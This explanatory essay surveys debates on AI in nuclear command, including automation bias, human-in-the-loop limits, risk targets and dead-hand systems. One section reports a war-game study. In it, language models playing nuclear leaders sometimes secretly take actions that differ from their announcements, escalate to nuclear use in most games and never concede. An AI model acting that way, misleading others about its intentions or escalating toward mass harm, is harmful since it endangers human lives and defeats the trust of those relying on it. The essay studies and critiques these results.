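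He gives technical and legal reasons, such as the lack of data from nuclear wars and a US law that calls for a human in the loop. His best reason is political, that leaders are too confident in their own judgment to hand over the most important decision of their lives. He adds that armed forces want AI for fast conventional fighting, where targets move and hide, while nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

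Slovic and Lin could accept nearly all of this. Singer himself goes on to say that AI makes it more likely that people will start a nuclear war, and he gives three mechanisms:

- **Arms racing.** Governments fear that a rival with a small lead in AI could win everything, so each feels less secure the more they all spend.
- **Miscalculation.** Deepfakes, errors in military software and overconfidence in new weapons could mislead leaders about what is happening or who would win.
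- **Machine speed.** AI helps hypersonic weapons maneuver around sensors and defenses, which leaves people less time to respond.

Miscalculation overlaps heavily with the flood of information that Slovic and Lin describe. Slovic, Lin and Singer also all worry about haste, and Singer notes that leaders under stress tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. The main disagreement is about advice. Singer thinks leaders would not follow an AI "contrary to their own judgment", which is probably true of most of them. But software that selects the reports and options leaders see helps form that judgment, and a confident leader may not notice its influence. Singer also underestimates how close AI is to nuclear decisions, at least in the United States, where Strategic Command already relies on it to interpret incoming data.

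They would also spend research money differently. Singer wants work on reducing the incentives for arms races, educating leaders about AI and regulating hypersonic weapons. Slovic and Lin's argument implies research on how a president receives information and options. The hypersonic gliders Singer describes take off on rockets, and satellites can detect the rockets' heat about as early as that of any other missile. This weakens his case for putting hypersonic weapons first, which is that they cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to under 10. Confirmation from ground radar does come later, which is a serious loss, but leaders would still have the satellite warning.

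Singer is right, though, that another test of what chatbots do in a war game would add little. A more useful study would repeat the Iran experiment with former officials, giving some of them a short written briefing and others the same facts in a rapid stream of AI-generated reports. If both groups chose a nuclear strike at about the same rate, the AI part of Slovic and Lin's argument would look much weaker.

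## Is keeping a human in the loop enough, according to the Bulletin's other authors?

The Bulletin authors who address this question directly say that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, mainly because people often accept software output they can't check. Diaz-Maurin edited Slovic and Lin's article, but he has no known editor credit on the Bulletin articles below.

### Why a person may miss the error

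Peter Rautenbach, a member of the Canadian Pugwash Group, gives the bluntest answer in *Keeping humans in the loop is not enough to make AI safe*, which the Bulletin published on February 16, 2023. He had explained his reasoning five months earlier in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022), published in *Arms Control Today*.

Rautenbach isn't against using AI. He thinks it could assess intelligence far faster than an analyst, without anger or fear, and could "drastically improve safety". What worries him is software that works exactly as its programmers built it and still gives a wrong answer that looks right. He describes several ways this could happen:

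- **Brittleness.** Small changes in the input can defeat a machine-learning system. Graduate students in California trained a program that consistently won at Atari games, and it fell apart when they added one or two random pixels to the screen.
- **Scarce training data.** Older ballistic missiles have long launch records, but developers may have to simulate newer ones, as well as nuclear war itself.
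- **Learned bias.** Amazon built a program to filter résumés, trained it on those of past successful candidates, who were mostly men, and found that it preferred men. Warning software could similarly learn to read too much into an adversary's routine activity.

Some of these examples are dated, and image recognition in particular has improved a lot since Rautenbach wrote. The data problem is harder to fix. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge. Warning software could perform well for 20 quiet years, but in its first real crisis both sides would be moving their forces in ways its data doesn't cover.

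Automation bias could keep the officer on duty from catching the mistake, and it has already led to deaths in conventional war. In March 2003 a US Patriot air-defense battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. More reliable software could even make the bias worse, as Keating feared.

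Opaque models also make human oversight harder. In July 2023 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *'Artificial Escalation'* to accompany a short film of the same name, made for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In the film, set in 2032, the United States and China adopt AI in nuclear command to give commanders better intelligence and more time, and then lose control of a crisis. The article argues that overruling a recommendation requires some understanding of how the system reached it, which even the designers lack. It concludes that officers under stress can't be expected to have that understanding, and that people would give up control "under the illusion that they still have it".

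A film made to persuade isn't evidence that events would go this way, and the argument about opacity is a bit too strong. An officer can overrule a model without understanding it if a separate radar shows an empty sky. But the radar data must reach the officer without passing through the same model, and Diaz-Maurin feared that in a fast war it no longer would.

The two Bulletin articles support different policies. "Artificial Escalation" describes putting AI into nuclear command as "a terrible idea" and calls for hard limits. Rautenbach expects it to happen anyway, because states fear falling behind, so he wants leaders to have more time. He favors lower alert levels and a move away from launch on warning, as does the Rome Declaration. These changes are the better remedy because they help with brittle software, biased software and tired officers. His fallback is to train operators to be skeptical,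 which would be easier to adopt but would do little for someone with a minute to decide.

One problem is that "in the loop" now means less than it used to. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the phrase historically meant that a person would "verify and analyze" the information from warning systems, deal with technical problems and make the launch decision. Recent pledges mostly cover only the launch decision. Rautenbach's objection is very strong if that decision is the person's only role, but much weaker if they can also really verify the warning information.

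Many people outside the Bulletin agree that keeping a human in the loop isn't enough, including some who are more hopeful about AI. In War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre expect well-designed AI to reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, but they also think that merely having humans in the loop won't be enough. So the disagreement is mostly about what else to require.

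### False information from outside the military

A leader can also get bad information from a phone. Andrew Facini made a related argument about the public in "Post-truth disasters: We're not ready for nuclear war on social media". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' November 20 newsletter, *Disasters in a post-truth world* (2025), advertised it as a new article. Diaz-Maurin reposted the article, perhaps because he thought it worth reading.

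Facini worries that citizens will turn to other sources in an emergency if the government has lost the staff and credibility to inform them. He thinks this would happen "even without the distortions present on social media platforms". Official information can be slow. When an emergency worker in Hawaii sent a false missile alert by mistake in January 2018, the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. AI had nothing to do with that error, but 38 minutes is longer than a missile's flight from Russia, and today anyone could spread convincing fake videos of explosions in that time.

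A month later, Héloïse Fayet extended the point to governments in "Algorithms of misperception: Managing nuclear risk in an AI world". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) quotes her as saying the challenge of the next decade includes managing how "nuclear realities are perceived, misperceived, and twisted".

Rules about launch authority don't address this problem. The military's own sensors would usually correct a false report of an explosion. They would be less useful against a forged recording of a foreign leader ordering an attack, because satellites can't show that a conversation never took place.

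### What language models do in nuclear war games

Two articles in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists discuss AI in war games, which governments use to explore crises before they happen. In one, published in 2023, Ivanka Barzashka argued that combining AI with war games could bring strategic advantage but needs ethical standards, accountability and oversight. Cameron Vega and Eliana Johns wrote the other, published in July 2024. Its headline is a call for humans to teach AI how to avoid nuclear war while they still can.

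The best-known experiment, the King's College London study that Singer criticized, came later. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each pair met six times, and each model played itself once.

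On every turn both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne scored the results on a scale that reached 1,000:

| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
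|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Strategic nuclear war by deliberate choice | 0% | 7% | 0% |

At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95% of games, a result that produced many of the headlines. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

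The last two rows differ because of a rule about accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 86% of games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one, the model had chosen a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule raised that choice by three steps. The war then ended the game, so the model had no chance to explain the mistake.

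Payne reasonably wanted to imitate the confusion of a real crisis, but his simulated accidents always made the crisis worse. Real accidents can also stop an order from arriving or leave a weapon on the ground. A fair summary is that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war but did choose large nuclear strikes, which is still alarming.

Another weakness of the 95% figure is that it counts every action scored at 450 or more as nuclear use, even though some of the higher options are only threats. In one game, Claude's stated reason for choosing a strategic nuclear threat was that it stayed "below actual nuclear use". Some of the 95% could therefore be games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, and accidents may have pushed other games to 450 or above.

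GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a developer who had tested the model only in open-ended games would have thought it very restrained.

For a human in the loop, the models' predictions matter more than their choices, because a leader might well ask software what the adversary will do next. The predictions were often good, but some failed when it mattered most. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the 19th, but GPT-5.2 chose the nuclear campaign. In another, Gemini wrote that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike, then predicted only a threat. A president reading that forecast would have seen a correct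 warning followed by a wrong prediction.

The error rates come from models predicting other models, so they shouldn't be applied to human leaders. Payne also had no human players to compare with, although he cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, dismisses the King's College games as offering "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". Its author prefers to give a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, then use it to explore specific conflicts, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. This is closer to the advice in the headline of Vega and Johns's article. It may also address one cause Payne suspects, that models learned from Cold War texts that treat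 small nuclear weapons as usable.

### Replacing the slogan with a number

Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan agree with Rautenbach that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. They point out that operators may also distrust AI completely and hesitate when speed is critical. But in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), they propose a different remedy. States would agree on a maximum chance of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year, and then show that their systems stay below it.

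The idea comes from nuclear power. US regulators used to require particular safety features, such as backup systems, without calculating how likely an accident was. After a 1975 study estimated the risks of reactor accidents, and especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators moved towards setting targets for risk. By 1986 the target for a large release of radioactive material was a chance of less than one in a million per year of reactor operation. Targets give operators more freedom in how they meet them. This approach suits AI, which changes too quickly for a fixed list of banned software.

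To estimate the risk, engineers draw an event tree. They start with something going wrong and multiply the chances that each safeguard fails. Here is an example with invented numbers, based on the case Saltini and Pan describe, in which AI reports a threat that doesn't exist:

1. The AI invents a threat once every ten years.
2. Backup systems fail to correct it 1 time in 100.
3. Operators who check the original sensor data miss it 1 time in 100.
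4. The leader orders a launch because of it 1 time in 100.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million per year, exactly at the limit. If the operators could see only data that the AI had already processed, and therefore missed half of the errors that reached them, the risk would rise to 1 in 200,000 per year, 50 times the limit. Both cases have a human in the loop, but the calculation shows how much that person's check reduces the risk, which the phrase "human in the loop" does not.

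The weakness is that nobody knows the real numbers. To show from experience alone that accidents are this rare, with 95% confidence, a state would need about 30 million years without one, so engineers have to build the estimate from its parts. They can test a reactor's pumps and valves thousands of times, but not how often a president would believe a false warning. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organizational factors poorly, and would keep several layers of safeguards that are unlikely to fail together. They add that if states find they can't calculate the risk, the attempt will at least have shown that promises of human control are inadequate. That's a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't make the resulting number more trustworthy.

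A limit would be hard to verify too. Saltini and Pan object that rules about software are difficult to check, but a rival would have to examine the same secret systems to check a claimed probability. The limit would also cover only accidents, so it would not count a strike ordered by a leader who understood the facts, as in Slovic and Lin's argument. It would therefore work better as a tool for engineers inside each government than as the main term of a treaty.

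### Why a state might want to remove the human

Rautenbach, Saltini and Pan all assume that governments want to avoid losing control. But deterrence can give a government a reason to give up control, because a threat can be more frightening if the government can't take it back. The Bulletin's *AI arms race* page includes an article on AI and deterrence by Stephen Cimbala and Lawrence Korb, but the most direct evidence of this comes from outside the magazine.

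Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, surveyed more than 100 members of the UK Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the British public. Everyone read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some were told that humans controlled the Russian weapons, and others that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO forces intervening.

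Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat, and Members of Parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down. The logic is that a human leader might be bluffing, since carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed alliance would be suicidal, but a computer doesn't take the consequences into account unless someone programs it to.

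The result for the public is more convincing than the one for politicians. On average, the members of Parliament did not find the automated threat more credible, so it's unclear why more of them would give in. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members felt less certain about a new technology that nobody can bargain with. The difference could also be due to chance. If the researchers divided about 100 politicians evenly and compared yes-or-no answers, the margin of error would be roughly 20 points, more than twice the difference they found.

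A real government would also have to convince its enemies that the system existed, whereas survey participants were told that it did. Leaders dislike giving up control, as Singer argues, and they would have good reason to bluff about having automated launch. But a bluff could be dangerous, since the other side might automate in response. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to automate launch, and they urge NATO countries not to. They would rather see states make their retaliatory forces harder to destroy, so that they have less fear of losing their leaders in a first strike. They also favor negotiating a legally binding ban, even though it might be impossible to verify.

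That fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. If the system detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official. Perimeter therefore kept a human in the loop, but this guaranteed little, because the official would be in a bunker with no leader to consult and little information beyond what the system supplied.

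Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States needs a dead hand of its own. No known Bulletin article since Diaz-Maurin joined takes their side. "Artificial Escalation" quotes the idea of a system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces", but only to reject it. The magazine is less hostile to AI in supporting roles. In February 2026 it held an online discussion, *Decision Time*, whose announcement called AI "a natural consideration" where leaders depend on vast amounts of data. The speakers, who did not include Diaz-Maurin, were to discuss which safeguards to keep. One speaker, the Mexican diplomat Eduardo Sánchez Kiesslich, had helped write a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2025.
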